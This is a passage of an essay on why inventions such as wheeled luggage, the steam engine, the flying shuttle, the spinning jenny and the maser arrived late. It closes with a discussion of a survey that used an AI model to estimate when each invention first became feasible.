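Smoother ground would have helped any wheeled case. A horizontal pull cannot get a wheel up a step as high as its axle, so a one-inch step stops a two-inch wheel. The McIntyres complained in 1949 that earlier wheeled cases were hard to steer and could injure people when they hit an obstacle. But railway stations had paved floors long before 1970. American cities built most of their kerb ramps after the federal disability laws of 1973 and 1990, too late to have made Sadow's case possible, though the ramps may have helped Plath's to spread.

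Better wheels don't explain the date either. Burnham managed with pram wheels and Sadow with furniture casters. Durability was a problem, but it remained one well after 1970. When *Which?* tested seven wheeled cases in 1978, only the most expensive, made by the Danish firm Cavalet, stood up to the tests, and even that one fell over when the tester let go of the handle. Poor quality therefore explains slow sales in the 1970s better than it explains the lack of a successful product before then.

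In The Roots of Progress, Crawford calls wheels on suitcases a niche that needs no special explanation, since he expects inventions with small markets to take longer to arrive. A small market should mean that few people try, yet at least ten did. His point fits better with how easily they gave up. Burnham never tried to sell her trunk, and Bloom dropped the idea after one refusal. No large manufacturer put much money into wheels until Sadow's case had sold.

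### The second wait

The availability of porters doesn't explain the seventeen-year gap between Sadow's case and Plath's, because passengers were already carrying their own bags when it began. Inventors also thought of tilting the case early in this period. In July 1972, three months after Sadow received his patent, Hager applied for one on a suitcase with two wheels at a bottom corner and a retractable handle at the opposite corner (*Luggage Transport Structure*, 1974). The user pulled out the handle and pivoted the case onto its wheels. Cavalet's case, which its designers patented the same year, also rolled upright and had a retractable handle.

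Samsonite's first wheeled suitcase, from 1974, had small wheels at the back and a strap at the front. Other makers followed that design through the 1980s and had little reason to change it while it sold.

The telescoping handle also suited small bags better than large ones. Hager, who was designing for big moulded cases, warned that a heavy load could break a weak handle that extended too far. He made his handle fold away flush because he thought one that stuck out could get damaged when the case was loaded onto an aircraft. A cabin bag largely avoids both problems, because it is light and stays with its owner. More people wanted such bags in the 1980s. The Henry Ford's *Travelpro Rolling Carry-On Suitcase, 1997* attributes this to airline deregulation, which brought more flights, bigger airports and more passengers hurrying through them with their own luggage.

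Plath first sold his bags to flight crews, and passengers saw the crews using them. Hagley's curator thinks uniformed pilots also made wheels look manly, which would support Marçal. But passengers may simply have seen that the bags worked well, and it is hard to separate the two effects.

If any idea was missing from this history, it was probably putting wheels and a long handle on a cabin-sized bag. Even so, Plath was not far ahead of others. In April 1987 Samsonite applied for a patent on a bag with two wheels along one bottom edge and an extendable handle for tilting it. In a later filing with the Canadian Intellectual Property Office, the company described this type as one of the most popular recent conveniences in wheeled luggage.

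### Why a cleverer inventor would have made little difference

Although the wheel is ancient, suitcases caught on only at the end of the nineteenth century, so a wheeled one became feasible around 1900. Burnham was using her wheeled trunk by 1928, so a working version took about thirty years at most. It took another forty years for one to sell well, and about fifteen more for wheels to become normal.

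Most of the delay was therefore due to weak demand, and then to slow adoption while the designs improved. A lack of insight explains little of it. A more capable inventor in 1930 might have gone straight to a light bag with a stiff handle, but travellers could still have handed their bags to a porter, and shops would still have expected no sales.

The suitcase is also poor evidence that intelligence matters little, because putting casters on a box is so easy that extra ability would make no visible difference. Burnham put wheels on luggage 41 years before Apollo 11, so the remark that people landed on the Moon first is wrong, although it gives the story much of its appeal.

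## Which other inventions were late, and were they waiting for an idea?

Among the other inventions that people call late, the flying shuttle is the most likely to have been waiting for an idea. Steam power is the most famous example, but one of the least likely to have been waiting for one. A carpenter could probably have built a spinning jenny centuries before 1764, but in most places it might not have repaid its cost.

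### Hero's spinning ball

In the first century AD Hero of Alexandria described a hollow ball mounted above a covered cauldron. Steam rose into the ball through a pipe, escaped through two bent tubes on opposite sides and made the ball spin. The device often comes up in debates about why the Roman Empire had no industrial revolution, sometimes as a steam engine that the Romans didn't use because they had too little interest in industry.

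The steam ball could do almost no work. Suppose a good fire puts five kilowatts of heat into the cauldron, which boils about two grams of water a second, and the steam leaves the tubes at 300 metres a second. The recoil is the mass of steam per second times its speed, or about 0.6 newtons, roughly the weight of a hen's egg. If the tube ends are 15 centimetres from the axis and the ball turns a thousand times a minute, the power is about nine watts, while a labourer turning a crank can sustain about 75 watts. Less than 0.2 per cent of the heat becomes work, even before losses to friction and leaks. One enthusiast spent five years perfecting a replica and got it to lift a weight on a small crane.

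Better workmanship would not have made Hero's steam ball a practical engine. Keyser's *A New Look at Heron's "Steam Engine"* points out that the joint where steam enters the ball must either fit tightly and rub or fit loosely and leak. The ball also spins too fast for simple gears to slow it down, and it is hard to attach a gear to a sphere. Hero knew about water wheels and had designed a windmill, so if he had wanted power he could have aimed a jet of steam at a wheel with vanes, as in Giovanni Branca's drawing of 1629. Keyser thinks the ball was meant as an argument against Aristotle, who held that nothing can move unless it pushes on something fixed outside itself.

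People also already had the idea of getting work out of heat. Howes writes in *Why Wasn't the Steam Engine Invented Earlier?* that for centuries people used simpler steam-jet vessels to blow on fires and to sharpen the flame of a lamp for bending glass. Leonardo da Vinci and the Ottoman engineer Taqi ad-Din both suggested using one to turn a roasting spit. In a comment on the essay, Crawford cites an estimate that James Watt's engine had 250,000 times the torque of Hero's device. Howes replies that this figure applies only to the spinning ball, although he suspects a jet aimed at vanes would also have been very weak.

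### What Newcomen's engine needed

Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 got its power from the weight of the air. Low-pressure steam filled a cylinder under a piston while a weight on the other end of a rocking beam pulled the piston up. A spray of cold water then condensed the steam. Steam takes up well over a thousand times as much room as the same mass of water, so condensing it left a partial vacuum. The atmosphere then pushed the piston down, which raised the pump rod at the other end of the beam.

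A piston 21 inches across has an area of about 350 square inches, and the air presses on each square inch with a force of nearly 15 pounds, so even half of a perfect vacuum produces a push of more than a ton. The first engine had a cylinder almost two feet wide and eight feet high, according to the University of Houston. It lifted about 130 gallons of water a minute from a depth of 150 feet and produced five and a half horsepower, several hundred times the power of the ball in the example above.

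The ancient historian Bret Devereaux (2022), in *Collections*, argues that the Romans could not have built Newcomen's engine or profited from it, even with a full set of drawings. The engine needed a strong, accurate cylinder. By Newcomen's time European rulers had spent three centuries paying for better cannon, and a cannon is such a cylinder with one end closed. The engine also wasted so much fuel that it made sense only where fuel was nearly free, which in practice meant at the top of a coal mine. Britain had deep coal mines because it had cut down most of its forests and turned to coal for heating in the sixteenth century. The Romans burned mostly wood and had no such mines to drain.

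Devereaux overstates the first point a little. Hero's book describes a pump with pistons, and Romans cast pump cylinders in bronze. Newcomen's early cylinders were brass, so iron was not essential. But a Roman pump cylinder was a few inches wide, and making a tight seal around a two-foot piston is much harder. The argument about fuel and mines is enough by itself to explain why nobody in Rome built such an engine.

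It is less clear whether the engine was late by seventeenth-century standards. Evangelista Torricelli concluded in 1644 that air has weight. Otto von Guericke pumped the air out from under a piston and used atmospheric pressure to lift 1,200 kilograms. Denis Papin then found that condensing steam also makes a vacuum. The historian of science H. Floris Cohen (2009) argues in *The Rise of Modern Science as a Fundamental Pre-Condition* that Newcomen could not have managed without this work, because the idea of empty space went against common sense and had no precedent anywhere. Ferguson also calls the discoveries an indispensable prerequisite. But Keyser describes an experiment of the third century BC in which Strato sucked air out of a metal sphere to show that a partial vacuum was possible, so Cohen's claim that there was no precedent is too strong. The discovery that air has weight does seem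 to have been new.

Howes used to accept this account, but changed his mind after reading a 1615 book by the engineer Salomon de Caus. It describes a fountain fed by closed copper vessels. The sun heated the air inside them, which pushed the water out, and when the vessels cooled at night they sucked in more from a cistern below. De Caus wrongly attributed the suction to nature's horror of a vacuum, but his device probably worked. Howes shows in *The origins of the steam engine* that the principle was much older, citing an experiment by Philo of Byzantium in the third century BC. Thomas Savery patented a pump in 1698 that used condensing steam in much the same way, and Howes thinks somebody could have developed a piston engine from it without Torricelli's work.

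De Caus's fountain is good evidence that Savery's pump could have been invented earlier, but weaker evidence that Newcomen's engine could have been. Someone who believes that nature abhors a vacuum has no reason to expect suction to fail at any particular height. Kaspar Kalthoff and William Petty both hoped to empty mines by suction in the 1630s and 1640s, and found that it stopped working at about 34 feet, the height at which a column of water weighs as much as the air above it. Torricelli's theory explains this limit, and a builder could also use it to work out that a piston with twice the area will push twice as hard. A craftsman might have found that out by trial. But Savery, who knew about the effects of atmospheric pressure, avoided pistons, perhaps because of the friction he complained about, as Howes notes in *Age of Invention*.

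So the steam engine was not late by Roman standards, which is one of the safest conclusions in this subject. But a small steam pump for houses and gardens might have come several decades before Savery's. Such pumps later found many buyers outside mining, which weakens Devereaux's claim that only coal mining could have supported an early engine. Howes draws a stronger conclusion, that people so rarely try to improve things that easy inventions can go unmade for centuries. The journalist Derek Thompson quoted that line in a post collected by upcarta.

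### The flying shuttle

His best evidence for this view comes from weaving. A loom holds a set of lengthwise threads, the warp, under tension. The weaver raises every other thread, passes a shuttle carrying the crosswise thread through the gap, then raises the rest and passes it back. Before 1733, weavers passed the shuttle from hand to hand, so the cloth could be no wider than their reach unless two people worked the loom together.

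John Kay put a wooden box at each end of the shuttle's path. A string ran from a handle to a small block in each box, and when the weaver jerked the handle, the block knocked the shuttle across the loom into the opposite box. A weaver could now work much faster with one hand and could make broad cloth alone.

Howes stresses that Kay added only wood and string and needed no science. He applied the device to wool, which had been England's main industry since the Middle Ages. The rewards were poor. Labour-saving machines of this kind were technically illegal, competitors copied Kay's patent, and angry weavers drove him to France. The nineteenth-century inventor Bennet Woodcroft wrote that millions of skilled workmen had woven in the old way for five thousand years without making any such improvement.

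Howes thinks that people pick up the habit of innovation from others, and that those who have never met an innovator may not think of changing anything. He gives the example of a conference with several hundred guests, whose name tags kept flipping over to the blank side. Everybody wanted to read the names, and writing a name on the blank side took only a few seconds, but only one guest did it.

Economic historians usually start from incentives instead. Robert Allen (2010) holds that inventions with momentous consequences did not need momentous ideas, and that people made them when it paid to do so. A faster shuttle might have brought little profit because, according to Devereaux, spinning took 80 per cent or more of the labour in making cloth from prepared fibre. Weaving was therefore at most a fifth of the work, so doubling its speed would save no more than a tenth of the total. Weavers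 who were already short of yarn would only run out of it sooner.

That objection explains why society gained little from the shuttle, but not why no weaver wanted one. For centuries, a weaver who owned a broad loom could have saved the wages of a second worker with the shuttle. Kay's bad luck is also poor evidence about his incentives, because he could not have known how things would turn out. He took out a patent, so he presumably hoped to make money.

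Five thousand years is too long, though. For much of that time European weavers used upright looms with weights hanging from the warp, and these were still standard in the Roman Mediterranean. Kay's shuttle ran on small wheels along a level track, and the horizontal loom, which could provide one, reached Europe only around the eleventh century. It seems a medieval carpenter could have made both the wheels and the boxes, so the delay in Europe was probably about six centuries.

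Howes's explanation is hard to reconcile with how common tinkering is today. In surveys from Britain, Finland, the United States and Japan, between 4 and 6 per cent of people said that they had invented or modified a product in the previous three years. Even a hundredth of that rate, among millions of weavers over six centuries, would have produced many tinkerers. Either medieval weavers tinkered far less than people do now, as Howes believes, or some of them tried and guilds or angry neighbours stopped them. It is hard to tell which, because a weaver who gave up would have left no record. Kay himself fits Howes's theory well, because he made reeds, the comb-like part of a loom, and had already improved them.

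Allen's work on the cotton trade supports Howes more than Allen seems to intend. Allen describes an illiterate weaver in eighteenth-century Lancashire who attached a treadle and a springy board to a carding tool, and says that people in England were inventing many similar machines at the time. High wages could explain this, but so could a spreading habit of invention. The shuttle was very probably late, and a missing idea is the best explanation for the delay. It is much more doubtful that the idea was missing because people generally lacked what Howes calls an "improving mentality".

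### The spinning jenny

The illiterate weaver was James Hargreaves, who invented the spinning jenny in about 1764. In *The Industrial Revolution in Miniature*, Robert Allen (2007) uses the jenny to make the most detailed case that an invention came late because there was no earlier demand for it.

A spinner at a wheel draws out a loose strand of cotton with one hand, lets a turning spindle twist it into yarn, and then winds the yarn onto the spindle. The jenny did the same with a row of spindles, all driven by belts from a single wheel. A sliding bar with clamps gripped all the strands and drew them out together. The story goes that Hargreaves saw a wheel topple over and keep spinning with its spindle upright, and realised that upright spindles would let him draw many threads at once. He had already tried to work several ordinary wheels together and failed.

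Allen thinks it was easy to come up with the idea of a spinning machine and hard to get the dimensions and sequence of movements right. Other people had already had the idea, and some machines may have been in use in Norwich early in the century. Working out the design took about three years and, by Allen's estimate, cost no more than £500, which was paid by Robert Peel, a farmer and cloth merchant. Somebody had to expect the machine to be useful before spending that much.

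It was useful only if the labour it saved was worth more than the machine, and a jenny cost about seventy times as much as a wheel. Allen works out the yearly return, r, that a woman spinning at home would earn by buying one:

price = sum over 10 years of (daily wage × days saved − maintenance) ÷ (1 + r)^t

Here t is the year, from 1 to 10. Allen's main case assumes that the spinner works 250 days a year for 40 per cent of a full day, which equals 100 full days, and that the jenny triples her output per hour. It therefore saves her two-thirds of that time, or about 67 days a year. The table gives the remaining values, based on his figures.

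| | England | France |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a 24-spindle jenny | 840 pence | 2,800 sous |
| Full day's wage | 6¼ pence | 9 sous |
| Price in days' wages | 134 | 311 |
| Wages saved in a year | 417 pence | 600 sous |
| Maintenance in a year | 84 pence | 280 sous |
| Yearly return | 38% | 2.5% |

Other investments paid about 15 per cent, so the jenny was worth buying in England but not in France. In India the return was −5.2 per cent, though Allen had to estimate the machine's price there. Under different assumptions, the English return ranged from 12 to 59 per cent, while the French return reached 15 per cent in only one case.

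The adoption figures are stronger evidence than these estimates because they don't rely on wage data. Britain had about 20,000 jennies by 1788. An official's son had brought one to France from Lancashire in 1771, and the French government had promoted it, but France had only about 900 in 1790, nearly all in state-aided factories. The French cotton industry was smaller, but not by nearly enough to explain the difference, since France imported 11 million pounds of raw cotton in 1786 and Britain imported 18 million. A thirteenth-century Chinese machine for spinning hemp fell out of use. If ignorance had been the only obstacle, these machines should have spread once people had seen them.

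Allen's critics have concentrated on his wage figures. For *Spinning the Industrial Revolution* (2019), Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider collected more than 2,500 records of hand spinners' earnings. Most women spun less than half a pound a day, though writers of the time claimed that a "sturdy" worker spun a pound. Their pay barely supported them and did not rise in the eighteenth century, so Humphries and Schneider conclude that it cannot explain the invention of spinning machines.

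The records don't include hours, and Allen (2018) answers in *Spinning their Wheels* that most of these women worked part-time. Many of the output figures also came from charities and spinning schools, whose workers were there because they could not support themselves or had not yet learned to spin. Each spinner at the one commercial business in that sample produced more than ten pounds a week. Humphries and Schneider reject this defence as unhistorical in *Wages at the wheel*. They also object that nobody knows how many spinners were as sturdy as Allen's, and that he dropped an unusually high wage for the early 1760s from his series without explaining why, which changed its trend in the years that matter most to the argument.

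The dispute over hours matters less to the English result than either side suggests, because Allen's equation depends only on the daily wage multiplied by the days worked. A woman who spins for 40 per cent of her time at 6¼ pence a day gains as much from a jenny as one who spins full-time at 2½ pence a day, a return of 38 per cent in both cases. Low hourly pay would therefore undermine the English result only if yearly earnings were also low.

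The French result is less robust because it depends on jennies standing idle for most of the day. If a French spinner had used the jenny all day, the same equation would give a return of about 42 per cent, provided the machine still lasted ten years and needed no more repairs. Heavier use would have worn it out sooner, so the true return would have been lower, but a French workshop with full-time spinners might still have found jennies worth buying.

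Demand probably did not depend on wages alone, either. Gragnolati, Moschella and Pugliese argue that the jenny was profitable only if its owners could sell much more yarn, and that for some time only England had a large enough market. Patrick O'Brien (2019), in *The Precocious Mechanization of a Global Industry*, adds that textile work has often moved towards regions with low wages, the opposite of what a simple high-wage theory would predict. He thinks settling the question would require comparable pay records for the same tasks and types of cloth, which nobody has.

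Allen also explains where spinning machines were invented better than he explains when. In his later work he says that they became much more profitable in the late seventeenth century, more than sixty years before Hargreaves's machine. Inventors spent some of that time on failed attempts, including one on which Lewis Paul and John Wyatt reportedly spent over £50,000 in the 1740s. The flying shuttle may have helped to end the delay by increasing weavers' demand for yarn. A lack of profit probably explains most of the delay, and a lack of ideas very little of it (moderate confidence).

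### Signals and telescopes

The Roots of Progress also lists the optical telegraph, a chain of towers that relayed messages by moving large wooden arms. Claude Chappe's first line, from Paris to Lille, opened in 1794. The invention looks thousands of years late, because the arms needed only timber, rope and pulleys, and generals had always wanted news quickly.

Telescopes account for most of that, as they do for naval flags. A person with good eyesight can separate two points about one-sixtieth of a degree apart, or nearly three metres at a distance of ten kilometres. Chappe's main beam was more than four metres long, with an arm of about two metres at each end. From the next tower, some ten kilometres away, an observer without a telescope could have seen that something was there but not which way the arms pointed. A telescope that magnifies twenty times reduces that limit to about 15 centimetres,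 which makes the arms' positions easy to read.

Without telescopes, Chappe's telegraph towers would have had to stand much closer together, so a line would have needed many more towers and crews. The alternative was fire, which people can see from far away at night. In the second century BC, Polybius described a way to spell out words with two groups of torches, but it was slow and didn't work by day. So the idea of signalling letter by letter was at least 1,900 years old when Chappe began.

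The telescope dates from 1608, so its absence explains only part of the optical telegraph's delay. Robert Hooke described a telegraph with telescopes and hanging symbols to the Royal Society in 1684, but nobody built it. The remaining 110 years of delay were probably due to the lack of a government willing to pay for a long line of manned towers. Revolutionary France, at war on several frontiers, finally paid for one. Sweden and Britain had their own lines within about two years, which suggests that the design was easy to copy or reinvent once a state wanted it. A lack of insight therefore explains almost none of the delay, though it is uncertain whether a richer or more frightened government would have built Hooke's version.

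### The stethoscope and anaesthesia

René Laennec invented the stethoscope in 1816. He wanted to listen to the heart of a young woman but thought it improper to put his ear to her chest, so he rolled some paper into a tube and found that he could hear better than with his ear alone. He soon replaced the paper with a wooden cylinder. Doctors had listened directly to the chest since the time of Hippocrates, and any of them could have made a tube.

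But a sound is of little use to a doctor who doesn't know what causes it. Laennec learned which noises went with which kind of damage by listening to many patients with chest diseases in a large Paris hospital and later examining the bodies of those who died. Few doctors before about 1790 had so many patients in one place, or expected to find a disease in a particular organ. The tube itself may have come two thousand years late, but a stethoscope useful enough to carry was perhaps only a few decades late. This is tentative, because simple uses such as hearing a faint heartbeat would have helped earlier doctors too.

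General anaesthesia is a stronger but more complicated case. In 1804 the Japanese surgeon Hanaoka Seishū removed a breast tumour from a patient he had made unconscious with a herbal drink. Its main ingredients, thorn apple and aconite, are poisonous. Hanaoka had spent about twenty years adjusting the mixture, testing it first on animals and then on people. His mother and his wife volunteered, and by the usual account his mother died and his wife went blind.

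An inventor could not simply try many versions of an anesthetic and keep the best, as in weaving, because a mistake could kill someone rather than just waste some thread. A drink is especially dangerous because it can't be removed once the patient has swallowed it. Plants also vary in strength, and a dose that puts one person to sleep may stop another's breathing. However intelligent Hanaoka was, he could not have worked out the right dose without tests, since nobody then understood how these drugs worked. With more intelligence he might have learned more from each trial, or used more animals, but it is hard to see how he could have avoided the danger.

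Danger explains much less of the delay in the West, where the first successful anaesthetics were gases and vapours. A patient who breathes ether falls asleep gradually and starts to recover when the surgeon takes it away. In 1800 Humphry Davy suggested that nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, might be useful in surgery. For the next four decades people inhaled it, and later ether, at parties and public shows. Crawford Long, a doctor in Georgia, noticed that guests at ether parties bruised themselves without feeling it. In 1842 he removed a tumour from a patient who had breathed ether, but he published nothing about it until 1849. William Morton's demonstration of ether in Boston in October 1846 made it famous, and surgeons in London were using it before the end of the year.

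That speed makes it hard to argue that surgeons did not want an anaesthetic, although before 1846 many took pride in operating fast and some believed that pain kept the patient alive. The parts existed, healthy volunteers were already taking the risk, and Davy had published the idea, but nobody followed it up. We can therefore be fairly confident that inhaled anaesthesia was about forty years late for lack of attention. Some writers count from the sixteenth century, when chemists could already make ether, and get a delay of three hundred years. That estimate is less convincing, because hardly anyone studied the medical effects of breathing gases before the late eighteenth century.

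### The maser

The ideas needed for the maser, the forerunner of the laser, already existed, but different people had them. A maser amplifies microwaves. When a microwave of the right frequency hits a molecule in the lower of two energy states, the molecule absorbs some of it. If the molecule is in the upper state, the microwave makes it release an identical wave. Albert Einstein described this process, called stimulated emission, in 1917. A gas of these molecules amplifies the microwave only if more of them are in the upper state than in the lower one.

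Normally there are fewer. In a gas at temperature T, the ratio between the two is

upper ÷ lower = e^(−hf/kT)

where f is the frequency of the wave, and h and k are physical constants. For ammonia at room temperature and a frequency of 24 gigahertz, the ratio is about 0.996. The two states are almost equally full, but the lower one has a slight majority, so the gas absorbs microwaves. Charles Townes and his colleagues at Columbia University sent a beam of ammonia through an electric field that drew off the lower-state molecules. The others flew on into a metal box that reflected the microwaves back and forth through the beam, and each passage made them stronger. Townes had the idea in 1951, and the device worked in 1954.

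Physicists had known about stimulated emission for over thirty years by then. Radio engineers had known since about 1912 that an amplifier becomes a steady source of waves if some of its output returns to its input, as it did in the reflecting box. But physicists mostly thought of stimulated emission as a small correction to absorption and had little reason to study amplifiers, while engineers seldom learned quantum mechanics. Townes was unusual in knowing both subjects. He was a physicist who had spent the war designing radar at Bell Laboratories. He later said the device could have come decades sooner.

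The maser was probably no more than thirty years late. Townes's group depended on good microwave sources and detectors, which improved enormously during the war, and on the reflecting box, which engineers developed in the 1930s. Joseph Weber in the United States and Nikolai Basov and Aleksandr Prokhorov in Moscow were working on similar ideas in the early 1950s, perhaps because radar had supplied both parts and physicists who understood electronics. It is difficult to separate the effects of the two, but the lack of someone who knew both fields seems likely to have delayed the maser by ten to twenty years.

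General cleverness was not enough to recognize that the maser would work. Isidor Rabi and Polykarp Kusch, who both won Nobel Prizes in physics, were as able as anyone in the field and knew what Charles Townes was proposing, but they told him it would not work and that he should stop wasting money on it.

### Sorting the cases

The table groups the inventions by what seems to have held them up longest.

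| Main obstacle | Invention | Likely delay | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing parts | Steam engine, counted from Hero | Little or none | High |
| Missing parts, then no government to pay | Optical telegraph | About a century after Hooke's proposal | Fairly high |
| No profit | Spinning jenny | Possibly centuries | Moderate |
| Dangerous testing | Hanaoka's anaesthetic | Unknown, but his trials alone took twenty years | Low |
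| Ideas in separate fields | Maser | Ten to thirty years | Moderate |
| An idea that nobody followed up | Inhaled anaesthesia | About forty years | Fairly high |
| An idea that nobody seems to have had | Flying shuttle | About six centuries | Fairly high |
| An idea that nobody seems to have had | Stethoscope | A few decades in a useful form | Low |

Drais's running machine and the flying shuttle were both late mostly because people had given little attention to the problems they solved. Both were cheap to try, and a failed attempt posed little danger.

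The conclusion about the flying shuttle would be the easiest to check. A weaver with a copy of a medieval loom and a carpenter limited to medieval tools could find out within a few weeks whether Kay's boxes and string would have worked.

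## How long do inventions usually wait once they can be built?

Most major inventions of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries seem to have come within about fifty years of when somebody could first have built them, but nearly a fifth took more than a century. The best evidence is a survey that Brian Potter published in his newsletter, Construction Physics, in 2026. Some of the survey's weaknesses make waits look longer than they were, and others make them look shorter.

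### Why famous cases are a poor sample

People write about late inventions because they were late, and the many inventions that came quickly get no such attention. Glassblowing is about 2,000 years old, according to Asterisk, but the earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting from 1338. Gas lighting came much faster. The first hot-air balloons flew near Paris in 1783, and balloonists soon wanted lighter gases. Jean-Pierre Minckelers began studying flammable ones and had a prototype gas light by 1785, two years after the first flights.

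A collection of striking delays can't show how common long waits are, because it would look much the same whether one invention in five was late or one in five thousand. The economist Matt Clancy makes a similar objection to lists of simultaneous inventions in *How common is independent discovery?* The lists show that two people can have the same idea at once, but not how often this happens, because nobody tried to make them complete. Measuring how common long waits are requires a list of inventions chosen for some reason other than their delay, and the date when each became feasible.

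Crawford proposed in The Roots of Progress that an economics student could turn his model of invention into equations, fit them to data and pick out the inventions that were measurably behind their time. Potter's survey supplies the dates that such a model would need, though it doesn't fit a model to them.

### How Potter got his dates

Potter had drawn up his list in 2025 for a different essay, *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* He started from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions, which is meant to include only those with a profound, global and lasting effect. He kept the ones from 1800 to 1970, about 190 in all, partly to make the list manageable and partly because records of earlier inventions often have gaps and historians may not have studied later ones yet.

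For the new survey, Potter asked Claude Opus 4.7, one of Anthropic's AI models, when a skilled team given five years could have built a working example of each invention. The hypothetical team could develop new engineering but couldn't use science that was still undiscovered. For each invention, the model gave an "earliest plausible" date, when the team might have succeeded, and a "straightforward" date, when the work would have been fairly routine. According to Marginal Revolution, Potter put the full prompt and answers online, so anyone can look up a date and dispute it.

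The model dated 166 of the inventions. Some of the other 24 may be discoveries rather than devices, since the list includes X-rays and the photovoltaic effect, and it makes little sense to ask when a team could have built those.

About 64 per cent of the dated inventions appeared within fifty years of the earliest plausible date, and 90 per cent within fifty years of the straightforward date. The table gives approximate numbers for the first measure.

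| Wait after the earliest plausible date | Inventions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 50 years | 106 | 64% |
| 50 to 100 years | 30 | 18% |
| 100 to 1,000 years | 22 | 13% |
| More than 1,000 years | 8 | 5% |

Even if all 24 undated inventions had waited more than fifty years, the share in the top row would fall only to 56 per cent.

An average would be misleading because it depends heavily on a few very long waits. The eight longest add up to at least 8,000 years, while the 136 waits of under a century add up to no more than about 8,300. Overlooking one prerequisite for a device that seems to have been possible in antiquity could therefore change the average a great deal, but it would barely change the share of inventions made within fifty years of becoming possible.

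Waits were shorter after 1900 than before, and they were longest in medicine and shortest in electronics. In the model's answers, the limit was missing technology far more often than missing science. This fits the fact that many inventions worked before anyone could explain them. For example, Nicolas Appert was preserving food in sealed, heated jars about half a century before Louis Pasteur showed that microbes spoil it. Tabarrok lists canning among the inventions that came well after they were possible, along with the Jacquard loom, which used punched cards to weave patterns.

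### Checking the aeroplane

The aeroplane shows how hard it can be to tell when an invention became feasible. The survey's date of the late 1880s assumes that light enough engines existed by about 1880.

That looks early if the engine was to burn petrol. In 1883 Gottlieb Daimler and Wilhelm Maybach ran their first small, fast petrol engine, which produced a quarter of a horsepower. The table compares two of their later engines with the Wrights', and its last column scales each engine to the Wrights' target of eight horsepower. The figures come from BenzInsider's *Gottlieb Daimler, Wilhelm Maybach and the "Grandfather Clock"*, Mercedes-Benz's *Daimler motor carriage 1886*, *Daimler Four-cylinder* and *1903 Engine*.

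| Year | Engine | Power | Weight | Weight per horsepower | Weight at 8 horsepower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1886 | Daimler carriage engine | 1.1 hp | 40 kg | 36 kg | 291 kg |
| 1894 | Daimler four-cylinder | 5.9 hp | 153 kg | 26 kg | 207 kg |
| 1903 | Wright engine | 12 hp | 82 kg | 7 kg | 54 kg |

The Wrights' aeroplane weighed about 340 kilograms with its pilot. At that weight, an engine like Daimler's of 1886, scaled up to eight horsepower, would have left about 50 kilograms for the wings, propellers and pilot. Large engines often weigh less per horsepower than small ones, and a team with five years could have made improvements. But the team would have had to cut the weight per horsepower by about four-fifths to match the Wrights' engine.

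The Wrights cast the body of their engine in aluminium. The aircraft-engine designer Leonard Hobbs judges in *The Wright Brothers' Engines and Their Design* that iron or bronze would have made it far too heavy. The process that made aluminium cheap dates only from 1886.

Steam engines might have made the airplane possible by the earlier date. *I. The Vertical Type*, a chapter from a history of aeronautics, reports that in the 1890s the inventor Hiram Maxim built a flying machine with two steam engines that together weighed 640 pounds and produced 362 horsepower. That is less than a kilogram per horsepower, far less than the Wrights achieved. But the figure leaves out the boiler, water and fuel, and Hobbs considers steam impractical for a machine as small as the Wrights'.

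Maxim's failure also suggests that power was not the only thing missing. He had thirty times as much power as the Wrights but never made a controlled flight. The Wrights saw control as the basic problem, so they began with gliders, which need no engine, and left power for later. In September 1901 Wilbur Wright told an audience of engineers that several builders had already made motors at half the weight per horsepower he needed. The brothers began designing their own motor shortly before Christmas 1902 and flew within twelve months, with a small workshop, one employed mechanic and a bicycle business that earned an average of at most about $3,000 a year.

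By about 1900, two careful amateurs could build an aeroplane engine, and they had put more effort into learning to control the machine than into the engine. Somebody could have started working on control decades earlier with wood, cloth and wire. If the aeroplane was late at all, it was probably partly because other inventors worked on the wrong problem.

The feasible date for the aeroplane could reasonably fall anywhere from the late 1880s to the late 1890s, which puts the wait between five and fifteen years. This uncertainty hardly affects the survey, because the aeroplane counts as a short wait either way.

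### A working example and a known target

Potter's question was about a working example, but many things that work aren't worth having. Tabarrok counts reinforced concrete among the inventions that could have come much earlier. The Romans had concrete and iron, so a skilled Roman team could probably have cast a beam with iron bars inside it. But smiths made iron in small batches and hammered it into shape by hand, so a builder who could use timber or a stone arch instead might well have found the beam too expensive.

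Light-emitting diodes, a more recent invention, raise the same difficulty. Asterisk gives three possible dates: 1927, when Oleg Losev made one that worked; 1962, when American companies reinvented them; and 1968, when Hewlett-Packard produced the first practical displays. Measuring from Losev's device to Hewlett-Packard's displays would give a false delay of about forty years, as with the light bulb. Where the survey measures this way, it overstates the wait.

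Unlike any real inventor, the imaginary team also knows what to build. Edison's laboratory spent about a year on platinum lamps before it settled on carbon, and Drais built two four-wheeled carriages before he tried two wheels. The imaginary team could have skipped that work. The feasible date is meant to exclude the time it takes to get the idea, so even a society full of keen and able inventors would have missed the date by some years. A wait of ten or twenty years is therefore weak evidence that anyone was slow.

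About 43 inventions, or a quarter of those with dates, came within fifty years of the straightforward date but more than fifty years after the earliest plausible one. Whether these were late is a matter of judgement, because it depends on how optimistic one is about the team.

### Can a language model date an invention?

Claude learned from text written long after all these inventions existed. *SciTBERT* (Gebhart and Funk, 2026) describes the danger of using such models to study the past. Later writing connects ideas that few people connected at the time, so a model trained on it can make an old concept look more coherent or more promising than it did to anyone alive then. The paper's models are much simpler than Claude and turn documents into lists of numbers for comparison, but the worry applies at least as strongly to a model that has to judge what engineers in 1850 could have done.

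Gebhart and Funk address this by training a separate model for each year, using only text from that year or before. Their earliest model stops at 2013, so it can't help with the telegraph. A vintage language model, trained only on text from before a much earlier date, would be less likely to draw on later knowledge. But it would have far less text to learn from, and it would have to assess devices that don't appear in its training text.

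Hindsight can make the estimated feasible date too early or too late. A model might omit a mundane prerequisite because historians did, as Crawford overlooked the brass bearings in Drais's machine, which makes the date too early. But histories of technology also tend to present an invention as the result of a series of steps. A model that learned from them may treat the last step before the invention as essential when people could have managed without it, which makes the date too late and the wait too short.

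It is hard to say which error is more common. Historians could find out by dating thirty of the inventions themselves without seeing the model's dates. If most of their dates fell within a couple of decades of the model's, the overall percentages would be fairly reliable even if some individual dates were badly wrong.

### The inventions that nobody has made

Even with a better judge, the list would include only inventions that somebody has already made. A similar survey of weaving in 1732 would have missed the longest wait in the trade, because the flying shuttle had probably been feasible for about six centuries but John Kay did not introduce it until 1733.

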